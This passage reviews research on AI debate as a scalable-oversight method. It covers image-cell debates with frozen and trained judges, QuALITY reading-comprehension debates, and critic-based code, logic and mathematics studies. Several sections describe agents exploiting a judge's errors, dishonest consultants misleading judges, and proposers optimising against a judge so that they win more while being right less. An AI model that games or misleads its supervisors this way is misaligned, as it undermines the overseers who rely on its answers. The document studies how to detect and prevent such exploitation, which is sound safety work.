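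The room for improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The oracle starts with an answer and searches 58,905 masks for one that makes the judge give it, so its score partly measures how easily the judge can be steered. On whitened CIFAR-10, the full-image network is wrong about 30% of the time, and in those cases the oracle searches for evidence that supports the wrong answer. Consultancy results on the same dataset show how often such evidence exists, with the single most convincing mask supporting a false class in 68% of images. A score near 70% therefore doesn't mean that four cells contain enough information to identify the class that often.

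### Holding the agents back

A consultant that searches every mask will find the few that mislead the judge most. To see how the judge's errors depend on the amount of search, the researchers replaced the agents with quantilizers, deliberately limited optimisers that Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser always takes the best one.

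This limit bounds the expected harm. If q is 1%, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as under a purely random choice, so the expected harm is at most 100 times what random choice would cause. The top 1% of 58,905 masks contains about 589, so a single freak mask has about a 1 in 589 chance of being chosen, instead of being certain to appear.

The quantilized consultant picks the class whose top masks have the best average score, then shows one of those masks at random. In the debates, each player picks at random from its best moves at every turn. The researchers didn't randomise the choice of class, since that would only have mixed random labels into the answers. At the weakest setting, where every mask or move is equally likely, both protocols therefore choose the same class that averaging over all masks would give.

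As the consultant grew stronger, its selection accuracy fell from that starting point on all six datasets, by 3.1 points on MNIST and as much as 22.8 on whitened MNIST. Debate stayed much closer to the average throughout. At its best strength, it beat the average by 2.87 points on whitened Fashion-MNIST, 1.90 on MNIST and less than one point on the others. These small leads are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best strength after seeing the test-image results.

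On five of the six datasets, judge accuracy rose as the consultant got better at finding evidence, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's mistakes. Accuracy peaked between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. When each protocol runs at its best strength, consultancy gives higher judge accuracy than debate on four of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Consultancy, best judge accuracy | Four-turn debate, best judge accuracy |
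|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.44% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, whitened | 79.46% | 75.76% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.71% | 77.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 63.17% | 64.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.35% | 42.88% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 35.93% | 33.34% |

The researchers conclude that when the judge is frozen, the opponent acts mostly as a regulariser, keeping the first agent away from the rare masks that fool the judge. Limiting the search has much the same effect.

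Adding an opponent, however, has one practical advantage over limiting the consultant's strength. Finding the consultant's best strength requires labelled test cases, and that strength differs between datasets. In four-turn debate, judge accuracy peaks at full strength on all six datasets, so nobody has to work out how much to limit the agents. For a supervisor who cannot check the answers, that could matter more than the point or two of accuracy that a well-tuned consultant gains.

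The researchers also tested debaters of unequal strength. A stronger opponent made the first agent's commitments slightly more accurate on nearly every dataset, but made the revealed cells harder for the judge to interpret. In a four-cell debate, half the evidence comes from the opponent, whose role is to lower the judge's confidence in a claim that is usually true. The researchers suggest giving the first agent three cells and the opponent one, but they have not tried it.

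### Training the judge on the game

In the second set of experiments, the judge learned from the evidence each protocol produced. At every training step, the agents played a game, searching for their best moves against the current judge, and training then adjusted the judge's network towards predicting the true class. The agents had no parameters to update, so they adapted to each new version of the judge immediately.

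This requires true labels, which Irving and colleagues had avoided needing by freezing their judge. The researchers wanted a judge limited only by its capacity, because the complexity-theory arguments for debate assume one. They argue that if debate beat consultancy only when the judge was naive, it would be working for the wrong reason. They don't present the method as a realistic way to train human judges.

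Each protocol got 1,296 evaluations per image because searching every mask at every step would have been too slow. The consultant scored 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debates, the first agent considered 36 pairs of cells and the opponent considered 36 replies to each. In four-turn debates, each agent considered six cells per turn, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible games.

The researchers tried three scoring rules:

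| Rule | When the opponent names a class | What the first agent tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Never | The judge's score for its own class |
| Symmetric | Before any cells appear | Its own class's score minus that of the opponent's class |
| Late commitment | After all the cells have appeared | Its own class's score minus that of the opponent's class |

Under the last two rules, the opponent may name the same class as the first agent. The researchers think realistic debates should allow this, because it is hard to define when two free-form answers are really different.

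Each debate had a control in which the judge saw the four selected cells in shuffled order, without knowing who had revealed which. The opponent still chose half of the cells, so the control measures the value of knowing who revealed each cell. Consultancy is the only condition without an opponent.

### When the judge cannot see the claim

In the first version, the judge saw only the cells, as in 2018. Its accuracy on MNIST with a consultant was 95.79%, which no debate matched on either measure.

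| Rule and number of turns | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled | Selection accuracy | Selection accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, 2 | 92.30% | 86.98% | 92.60% | 91.43% |
| Asymmetric, 4 | 85.19% | 73.67% | 86.81% | 87.11% |
| Symmetric, 2 | 58.41% | 57.85% | 93.80% | 94.26% |
| Symmetric, 4 | 58.55% | 57.77% | 88.62% | 88.19% |
| Late commitment, 2 | 87.83% | 86.80% | 88.08% | 92.11% |
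| Late commitment, 4 | 81.35% | 72.48% | 84.61% | 86.43% |

Shuffling lowered judge accuracy by 5.3 points in two-turn asymmetric debates and by 11.5 points in four-turn ones. This could mean that the judge interpreted a cell differently when an opponent chose it, as the theory says it should, or only that the judge used the labels to work out which class the first agent was defending. The selection figures fit the second explanation better, because shuffling barely changed them under the asymmetric rule, and they were higher with shuffled evidence under late commitment.

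The symmetric rule reduced judge accuracy to about 58%, slightly below the accuracy with random masks. If the first agent's class is strong enough to beat any rival, the opponent's best choice is to name the same class. Their scores are then equal whatever they reveal, so neither agent has a reason to pick informative cells. The first agent can still commit to the right class, because it chooses by considering how each class would fare in the game.

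Late commitment fixes this by keeping the outcome open until all the cells are visible. With two turns, it raised judge accuracy from 58.41% to 87.83%. The asymmetric rule reached 92.30%, but the researchers worry that free criticism could make a judge too doubtful of good answers. They recommend testing late commitment in language-model debates, although it did not give higher accuracy than a pure critic in their experiments.

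### When the judge can see the claim

In the second version, the judge saw both the cells and the class each agent had committed to. Judge accuracy and selection accuracy became almost identical because the judge learned to adopt the first agent's claim.

The task still isn't trivial, because the agent commits to whichever class the judge will score highest, and a judge that accepted every claim would let it name any class. Training on true labels discourages this by penalizing the judge for accepting false claims that the cells could have exposed. But a small network that sees four cells cannot detect every false claim, so some still score higher than the truth.

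| Protocol and number of turns | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled | Whitened Fashion-MNIST | Whitened Fashion-MNIST, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.42% | | 75.46% | |
| Asymmetric, 2 | 93.34% | 94.07% | 75.26% | 75.87% |
| Asymmetric, 4 | 88.91% | 87.90% | 65.47% | 67.85% |
| Symmetric, 2 | 94.02% | 93.32% | 76.10% | 74.30% |
| Symmetric, 4 | 88.29% | 88.12% | 67.54% | 65.96% |
| Late commitment, 2 | 94.07% | 93.81% | 75.38% | 75.36% |
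| Late commitment, 4 | 88.78% | 87.62% | 66.79% | 65.98% |

No debate beat consultancy by as much as a point. The largest lead came from the two-turn symmetric rule on whitened Fashion-MNIST. Knowing who had revealed each cell helped the judge by an average of 0.4 points on MNIST and 0.2 on whitened Fashion-MNIST, and the shuffled judge did better in three of the twelve comparisons. The judges in this version could see the claim, but they also used a narrower network than the judges that couldn't, so the visible claim may not fully explain the change in how much attribution helped.

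Training the judge removed debate's lead over consultancy, mainly by improving consultancy. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, consultancy rose from 50.62% with the frozen judge to 75.46%, while two-turn asymmetric debate rose only from 73.30% to 75.36%. Persuasion games predict this result for a judge that is no longer naive.

Part of the improvement could have come from a weaker consultant, since it now searched 1,296 masks instead of 58,905. A supplementary run suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. With judges trained on the protocol, raising the consultant's search from 324 masks to 1,296 increased its accuracy on whitened Fashion-MNIST from 73.57% to 76.58%, whereas more search had reduced its accuracy with a frozen judge.

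Training also changes what the experiment measures. A consultant that searches for the highest score, combined with a judge that learns from the result, amounts to a single image classifier that looks at 1,296 masks and learns from its final answer. Debate is a similar classifier that combines the scores differently. The study has no averaging classifier trained this way, because the judge behind the average learned to classify one mask at a time. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, a later version of that average scored 64.57%, compared with 76.58% for the trained consultancy, but nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if the judge had trained on the averaged answer.

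### Was the search really matched?

With trained judges, two-turn debates did much better than four-turn debates, by up to ten points, and the researchers found no clear reason. The limited search is a likely explanation, because when the agents ran a full search against the frozen judge, four-turn debates gave slightly higher judge accuracy on all six datasets.

The search budgets were equal in total but left the first debater with very different choices. Suppose one particular cell would make the first debater's case. In a two-turn debate, the debater considers 36 candidate pairs, and there is an 87% chance that at least one includes that cell. In a four-turn debate, the debater considers six random cells on each of its two turns, and the chance that the cell is among them is only about 30%. The consultant considers 1,296 masks, which almost certainly include the cell many times.

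Giving debate and consultancy the same number of judge evaluations is a reasonable way to match their computation. But even with two turns, the first debater had far fewer options than the consultant, because much of the search went into the opponent's replies. A debate that only equals consultancy under these conditions may be using its evidence rather well. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller search of 144 games or masks each, two-turn debate reached 45.99% and consultancy 44.94%. The researchers estimate that this difference is not statistically significant. They trained one judge for each arm, so differences of about a point could also come from chance in training.

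### One bit of argument per cell

The agents in these games cannot explain why a cell matters. To test a minimal form of argument, the researchers let the agents attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each revealed cell. The bits had no preset meaning, but the judge could learn to interpret them during training. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate judge for each protocol without the bits, keeping the number of masks searched the same. The table gives the change in judge accuracy from adding the bits, in percentage points.

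| Protocol | Whitened Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −1.04 | −0.33 |
| Two-turn debate | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| Four-turn debate | −0.20 | +0.25 |

The agents used the bits, but the bits didn't help. In the debates, between 70% and 87% of the information in the first agent's bits was about its own claim, which the judge could already see. Less than 2% of the information in any debater's bits was about the true class beyond what that claim revealed.

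This is weak evidence about arguments in general. Four bits can form only 16 messages, too few to describe what a cell shows or to challenge a description. The researchers also point out that a judge with unlimited computing power would not need arguments, because it could work them out from the evidence. Arguments should help most when the judge can see everything it needs but cannot process it all, but in this game the judge's main problem is that it doesn't see 32 of the cells.

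The researchers also tried a design in which the judge had to say only whether the first agent's claim was correct. For ten of the thirteen judges, selection accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, even as the judges' training loss steadily improved. This is probably because once most claims are false, a judge can do well by rejecting nearly all of them, and the agent then has no reason to find the right answer. As a general lesson, the researchers advise training the judge to give a probability for every possible answer.

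### What the images leave out

These results support the view that the opponent mainly prevents exploitation, at least in this game. Debate stays close to the average with a frozen judge, a limit on search protects the consultant too, and debate's lead disappears when the judge learns. But the game is a weak test of the complexity-theory argument, because the players claim only a class and a single cell rarely rules one out. The judges are also small networks with two convolutional layers, and the researchers don't rule out that larger ones could make better use of an opponent.

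The average over masks is also unusually strong for images, where random cells tend to favour the true class. The researchers contrast this with answering a specific question from random lines of a book. Most lines would be irrelevant, and readers might lean towards a wrong answer on average.

Few other image debates can fill these gaps. Kovařík and Carey mention that Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier in 2019. A 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues included questions that combine images and text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes debate's gains over consultancy in that comparison, across several kinds of task, as smaller than those in experiments with hidden passages. In such tasks, the agents argue in words, so the effect of evidence is harder to isolate than in a game where they can only reveal cells.

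The 2026 study also never lets the judge choose its own cells, so its results don't show how much of the gain requires an informed selector. On MNIST, even a fixed set of cells might do well. The digits sit in a central 20-by-20-pixel box within a 28-by-28 image, which leaves most of the 20 cells around the edge almost blank. A random mask contains fewer than two of the 16 inner cells on average, so a judge that merely avoided the edge would see more than twice as many.

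Someone could test this with little compute, because the researchers have published the frozen judge's scores for the masks of the test images. They could choose the best fixed mask on half of those images and score it on the other half without training anything. Testing adaptive choice would take one more network, such as a GDFS policy that uses the frozen judge as its predictor. They could then compare its accuracy with the judge's accuracy on MNIST, which is 60.59% with random cells, 90.44% with a consultant and 89.86% with a debate.

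## What explains the gains when debaters can read a text the judge cannot?

Players in the image games can only reveal cells. In debates about a written story, debaters quote from a text the judge can't read and also argue about what the quotations mean. Researchers can separately remove the arguments, the replies or one side's quotations, so these experiments come closer to showing which part helps the judge.

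Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its creators tested the questions on some readers who had unlimited time and others who had 45 seconds. Debate researchers favour questions that unhurried readers got right and most hurried readers got wrong. They usually keep two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

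In the later experiments, software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the story. A genuine quotation therefore works like a revealed pixel, since a debater can choose it to mislead but cannot forge it. The software does not check the debater's own words.

### Snippets with and without arguments

The first QuALITY debates gave judges some access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers defended assigned answers, using an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three snippets from the story for each. Then 194 crowd workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They had either the story alone, the story and both sides' snippets, or the story, snippets and arguments.

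The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the snippets but no arguments. Workers with only the story had to search it for evidence themselves, so the snippets supplied something that most could not find in the 90 seconds allowed. But clicking on a snippet took the worker to that place in the story, so the snippets also served as an index.

The same team then added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where writers attacked the existing arguments and added further snippets. The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

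| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| All snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| All snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments made a significant difference. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). But the judges could read a good part of a short story in five minutes, so they may not have needed the debaters much.

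### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, with human judges.

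| | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point lead of human debate over human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debate achieved this lead even though its judges saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancy.

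In a consultancy, the judge lacked evidence for the other side. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Since 26% of consultancies ended in error, this failure occurred in about 13 or 14 of every 100 consultancies, which is more than the ten-point gap. Some of those judges might have erred anyway, because a single error could have several causes.

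Michael and colleagues also suspect that the exchange itself helps. A claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story cannot refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations. Irving and colleagues described the same mechanism in their game with the photograph of a cat. But Michael and colleagues' experiment has no condition in which judges see both sides' cases without any exchange, so it can't show how much the replies contributed.

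Debate had no advantage with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent has little to add if judges can already tell that the consultant is wrong.

### What happens without the arguments

The models soon became better debaters, partly because researchers selected their most persuasive drafts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models write 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince the judge. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds and was limited to 900 words in total.

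| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| An assigned consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The top row shows how well judges can do by guessing from the wording. The bottom row gives a ceiling, but not under the same token limit, because the typical story is about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the two rows.

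Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in which the models could only quote, and others in which they could only argue. The model judge did worst with arguments alone, because a liar could invent a different story. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the liar more than the honest side. The pattern was the same in the consultancies, so the value of quotations does not depend on having an opponent.

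People seem to rely on the quotations too. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find debates more natural to read with them.

Longer exchanges did not help the model judges either. Their accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became noticeably less accurate after that. In the first round, both debaters write at the same time without seeing each other's arguments, so a one-round debate contains no rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three.

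The human judges' mistakes also suggest that evidence mattered more than replies. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Failure to answer the opponent properly contributed to 26% of the mistakes.

### Who should choose the quotations?

Even when debaters only quote the text and make no arguments, two advocates still choose what the judge reads. Researchers could test whether advocates are needed by comparing their quotations with those chosen by a reader who has no answer to defend.

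The closest evidence comes from the much shorter exam passages that Perez and colleagues used in 2019. People did about as well with sentences chosen by a neutral person as with those chosen by the best competing agents, and a simple search for sentences resembling the question came within five points. The agents' selections also helped question-answering models handle longer passages and harder questions. These results are encouraging for methods that only select evidence, but QuALITY is a harder test. Michael and colleagues chose questions that readers could not settle from a sentence or two, and a search for similar wording may miss passages that matter only in combination.

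The main comparisons in the QuALITY studies do not include a neutral retriever, or a judge who searches the hidden story under the same word limit. The workers who had 90 seconds with the story come closest to such a judge, but their limit was on time rather than text, and they were given the snippets as well as the story.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Human debates revealed about 970 characters of the average story. One group of judges could read the same amount of text in passages they found with a search tool, and another could read 970 characters chosen by a neutral reader who knew the question but not which answer was marked correct. If the neutral reader's selection worked as well as a debate, the gain would come from informed selection. Without such a test, the QuALITY results can show how much the exchange of arguments adds, but not whether the evidence has to come from opposed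 sides.

### What assigned consultancy takes away

Replacing a debate with a consultant who is assigned a side removes the replies and the other side's evidence, and it also makes the judge's only adviser wrong half the time. The resulting drop in accuracy therefore can't be attributed to the loss of an opponent alone.

Because a coin flip decides whether a consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, however good the evidence. A judge who agreed with 90 consultants in every 100 could be right at most 60 times, and only if the other ten were all arguing for the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Its score of 54% with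 consultants therefore reflects its credulity as well as the missing evidence. The human judges were less trusting, and their gap between debate and consultancy was 10 points, compared with 22 for the model judge.

An adviser that could choose its side would be wrong less often, and the human results from Michael and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this would matter. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time, so accuracy with them was 60%. If half the consultants were dishonest, the overall figure of 74% implies that accuracy with honest ones was about 88%, slightly above debate's 84%. An adviser that was right with probability r would then match debate when

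0.88r + 0.60(1 − r) = 0.84

which gives r ≈ 0.86. On these numbers, debate is better if the adviser picks the wrong answer more than about one time in seven. The calculation assumes that judges would treat a volunteer like an assigned consultant. In fact they would probably trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues' results fit this estimate. They used three tasks with a hidden text: QuALITY, questions about Wikipedia articles, and hard science questions where the text was an expert's explanation of the answer. All but the weakest judge model did better with debate than with assigned consultancy, and every judge did best with the full text. The researchers approximated open consultancy by keeping only the consultancies where the adviser's assigned answer was the one it would have chosen. These advisers were right on 88% of questions,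 and judges were more accurate with them than in the equivalent open debates.

But when the adviser was wrong, judges noticed far more often in a debate. This matters for training, because a judge who accepts an adviser's mistakes will reward them. An average can hide this problem when most of the adviser's answers are right. An adviser trained to persuade would also search for the answer that is easiest to defend. Kenton and colleagues' advisers hadn't done this, so real open consultancy could produce more convincing mistakes.

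People can benefit considerably from a single unreliable adviser, even without a debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an error-prone assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Kenton and colleagues liken that arrangement to open consultancy.

### Both cases without an exchange

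Arnesen and colleagues designed two stronger baselines that give the judge a case for each answer. They trained a small language model (8 billion parameters) to win two-round debates against copies of itself, and trained another copy as a consultant. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from the two earlier projects so that its stated confidence would match its accuracy and it would be less likely to agree with a lone consultant. They also instructed it to consider whether an honest consultant would have had a stronger case.

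In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. This corrects for a judge who believes everybody too readily. Suppose the judge gives the honest consultant an 80% chance of being right and the liar 70%. Without averaging, the judge sides with both consultants and is right half the time. Averaging gives the honest consultant's answer a 55% chance, so the judge chooses correctly.

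In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches before deciding. Neither consultant has seen the other's speech, so the judge gets a case for each side but no rebuttals.

The table gives accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over all stages of training. The researchers also let the debating model choose a side on each question before its self-play training, and split the questions by whether it chose the right answer. It did so on 66% of them.

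| Arrangement | All questions | Model picked the right side | Model picked the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Hearing a case for each answer, even in separate sessions, accounts for four of them, and reading the two cases side by side adds three. The remaining two points, about a fifth of the gap, come from everything else that distinguishes debate from double consultancy.

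Even those two points may not be due to rebuttal, because the consultants and the debaters had trained on different tasks. During training, the debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants came to quote 70% fewer, though that decline was barely significant, and their second speeches mostly repeated quotations from the first. The consultants' tricks were also more specific to the judge they had trained against and worked less reliably on another model.

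Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of the debate format by repeating the experiment with a single round. With one round, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge, since nobody can reply in either. Before self-play training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the models trained for debate, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates as after two-round debates. For these models, the opponent probably helped mainly by making debaters better at presenting evidence during training, and its replies added little to the judge's accuracy.

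On questions where the model picked the right side, debate beats double consultancy by only 0.3 points, so almost all of its lead over a single consultant comes from the judge seeing both cases. On questions where the model picked the wrong side, debate beats double consultancy by 3.7 points, about two-fifths of its total lead over a single consultant. An adviser free to choose a side would tend to defend a falsehood on these questions, so debate's small average advantage over double consultancy may understate how useful an opponent is when it is most needed. Better training for debate could explain this difference just as well as rebuttal could.

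At least three-quarters of the gap between debate and assigned consultancy in this experiment comes from giving the judge both sides' cases. Direct rebuttal accounts for at most about a fifth, and possibly none. Khan and colleagues' one-round debates, which used stronger models, support the same conclusion but do not provide a comparable breakdown.

The split could be different for debaters who are better at answering each other. Michael and colleagues' judges rated GPT-4's engagement with its opponent at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in their human debates came after one round. This might mean that skipping the replies makes judges less accurate, although judges who stopped early may often have been right too. The models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. Repeating double consultancy with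 skilled people or current models would show whether rebuttal becomes more valuable as debaters improve.

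## Does debate help when no part of the problem is hidden from the judge?

In the experiments with images and stories, debate could help simply by showing the judge material it couldn't otherwise see. A judge of a computer program or a logic puzzle usually sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so revealing hidden material can't explain a gain. Debate might still help if the judge can't do the reasoning itself, lacks background knowledge that the debaters have, or can check any single step but can't tell which one to check.

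That last case still involves a choice of evidence. Suppose a program works on every input except lists that contain a repeated number. The judge could trace the program by hand on any list, but it has time for only a few and must pick them before it knows the results. A critic that has already found the failure can give the judge a single list to trace, such as [2, 2]. Like an informed selector, the critic chooses the evidence after seeing the result, even though the judge can see every line of the program.

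In a 2024 comparison, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly when nothing was hidden from the judge. The studies from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to debate, but they use "debate" for quite different arrangements.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same developer. Three pairings worked on 976 programming-contest problems, and the other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The debater was always the better solver, sometimes by a little (67.7% against 59.0% for gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B) and sometimes by a lot (62.5% against 12.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash).

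One copy of the stronger model proposes an answer and defends it. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Elasky and Nakasako introduced this format in an earlier study of coding and reasoning debates, posted in February 2026. The group also tried debates between two proposers but soon dropped them, because debaters judged only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

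The baseline is open consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic. The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 weights the two scores equally, so wrong answers count as much as right ones even if they are rarer.

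Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code, 14.0 for the Gemini pairing and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. A simpler judge prompt cut the larger Qwen pairing's gain to 7.3 points. The other two pairings, gpt-oss and a smaller Qwen, showed no significant change.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

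| Task and pairing | Answer alone | Answer and the proposer's defence | Answer and the critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, larger Qwen | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, smaller Qwen | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics, larger Qwen | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
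| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Where debate helped most, nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message. Adding the rebuttals changed the score by less than two points in seven of the eight rows and lowered it by five points in the other.

The benefit of debate on mathematics also depends on the baseline. With gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge does just as well when it sees the answer without any arguments. The proposer's defence made the judge too trusting, and the critic corrected this. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points but beats the answer alone by only 4.9. On logic, and on code with the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did learn something from the debate, which beats the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

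### When the critic is worth hearing

The researchers found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the judge was already about as good at this as the critic. Being better at checking than at solving wasn't enough, because this was true of every debater. Their solo solve rates of 60–74% rose to 76–91% when the same model checked an answer.

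The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the transcripts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also few to base a rule on.

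In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A supervisor could therefore have used the critic's verdict without a judge, at least while the critic had no reason to mislead anyone. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly rubber-stamped the critic's verdicts. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss the figures were 0.903 and 0.564, and for the smaller Qwen pairing 0.775 and 0.522. A judge that copied every verdict would score 1 and 0, so these judges rejected a mistaken critic's verdict about half the time. Part of the drop may be because the problems critics get wrong are harder.

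When debate helped, it mostly helped by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. The critic typically gave the judge something to check, such as an input that breaks the program or an example grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit. For training, preventing wrong acceptances is more valuable than preventing wrong rejections, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

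A commenter in the forum discussion objected that a judge who accepts answers too often gets a lower macro-F1, even if the judge is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right and the judge guesses at random. Its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts half the answers and 0.40 if it accepts 90% of them, although its accuracy is 50% in both cases. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept an answer, so macro-F1 could favour debate.

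Acceptance rates have only a small effect here. On code, the larger Qwen judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debates and 86.4% in consultancies. Random judges with those acceptance rates would differ by about one point, but the actual gap was 14 points. In the three successful pairings, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) rose by 13 to 14 points, and plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9.

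The same commenter's other objection, that a critic free to agree looks more like an extra grader than an opponent, is harder to answer. The researchers accept that their format is not adversarial. A second opinion from a more capable checker best explains their gains. If the result of the code test with a second consultant generalizes, the gains don't come from spending more computation on advocacy.

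### More computation, or a stronger opponent?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) separates these two explanations more directly. The researchers wanted to estimate the effect of training a model on a judge's verdicts without doing the training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored each exchange by the probability it gave to the proposer winning.

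The researchers then simulated a proposer that tries n solutions and submits the one with the highest score. If the 50 solutions are ranked by score, with 50 the best, the chance of submitting the solution with rank r is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the top-scoring solution has an 18% chance and the low-scoring ones have almost none. The same method can strengthen the critic by favouring critiques that lower the proposer's score. The measure of success is how often the submitted solution is right, which corresponds to selection accuracy in the image experiments.

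On programming problems, a proposer that optimised against the judge alone won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic's message stopped this. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of a random one, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task (programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean). So the critique helped, but trying harder to win had no detectable further benefit. The study could have missed a small benefit because its main analysis covered only 28 problems, which cost about $500 each.

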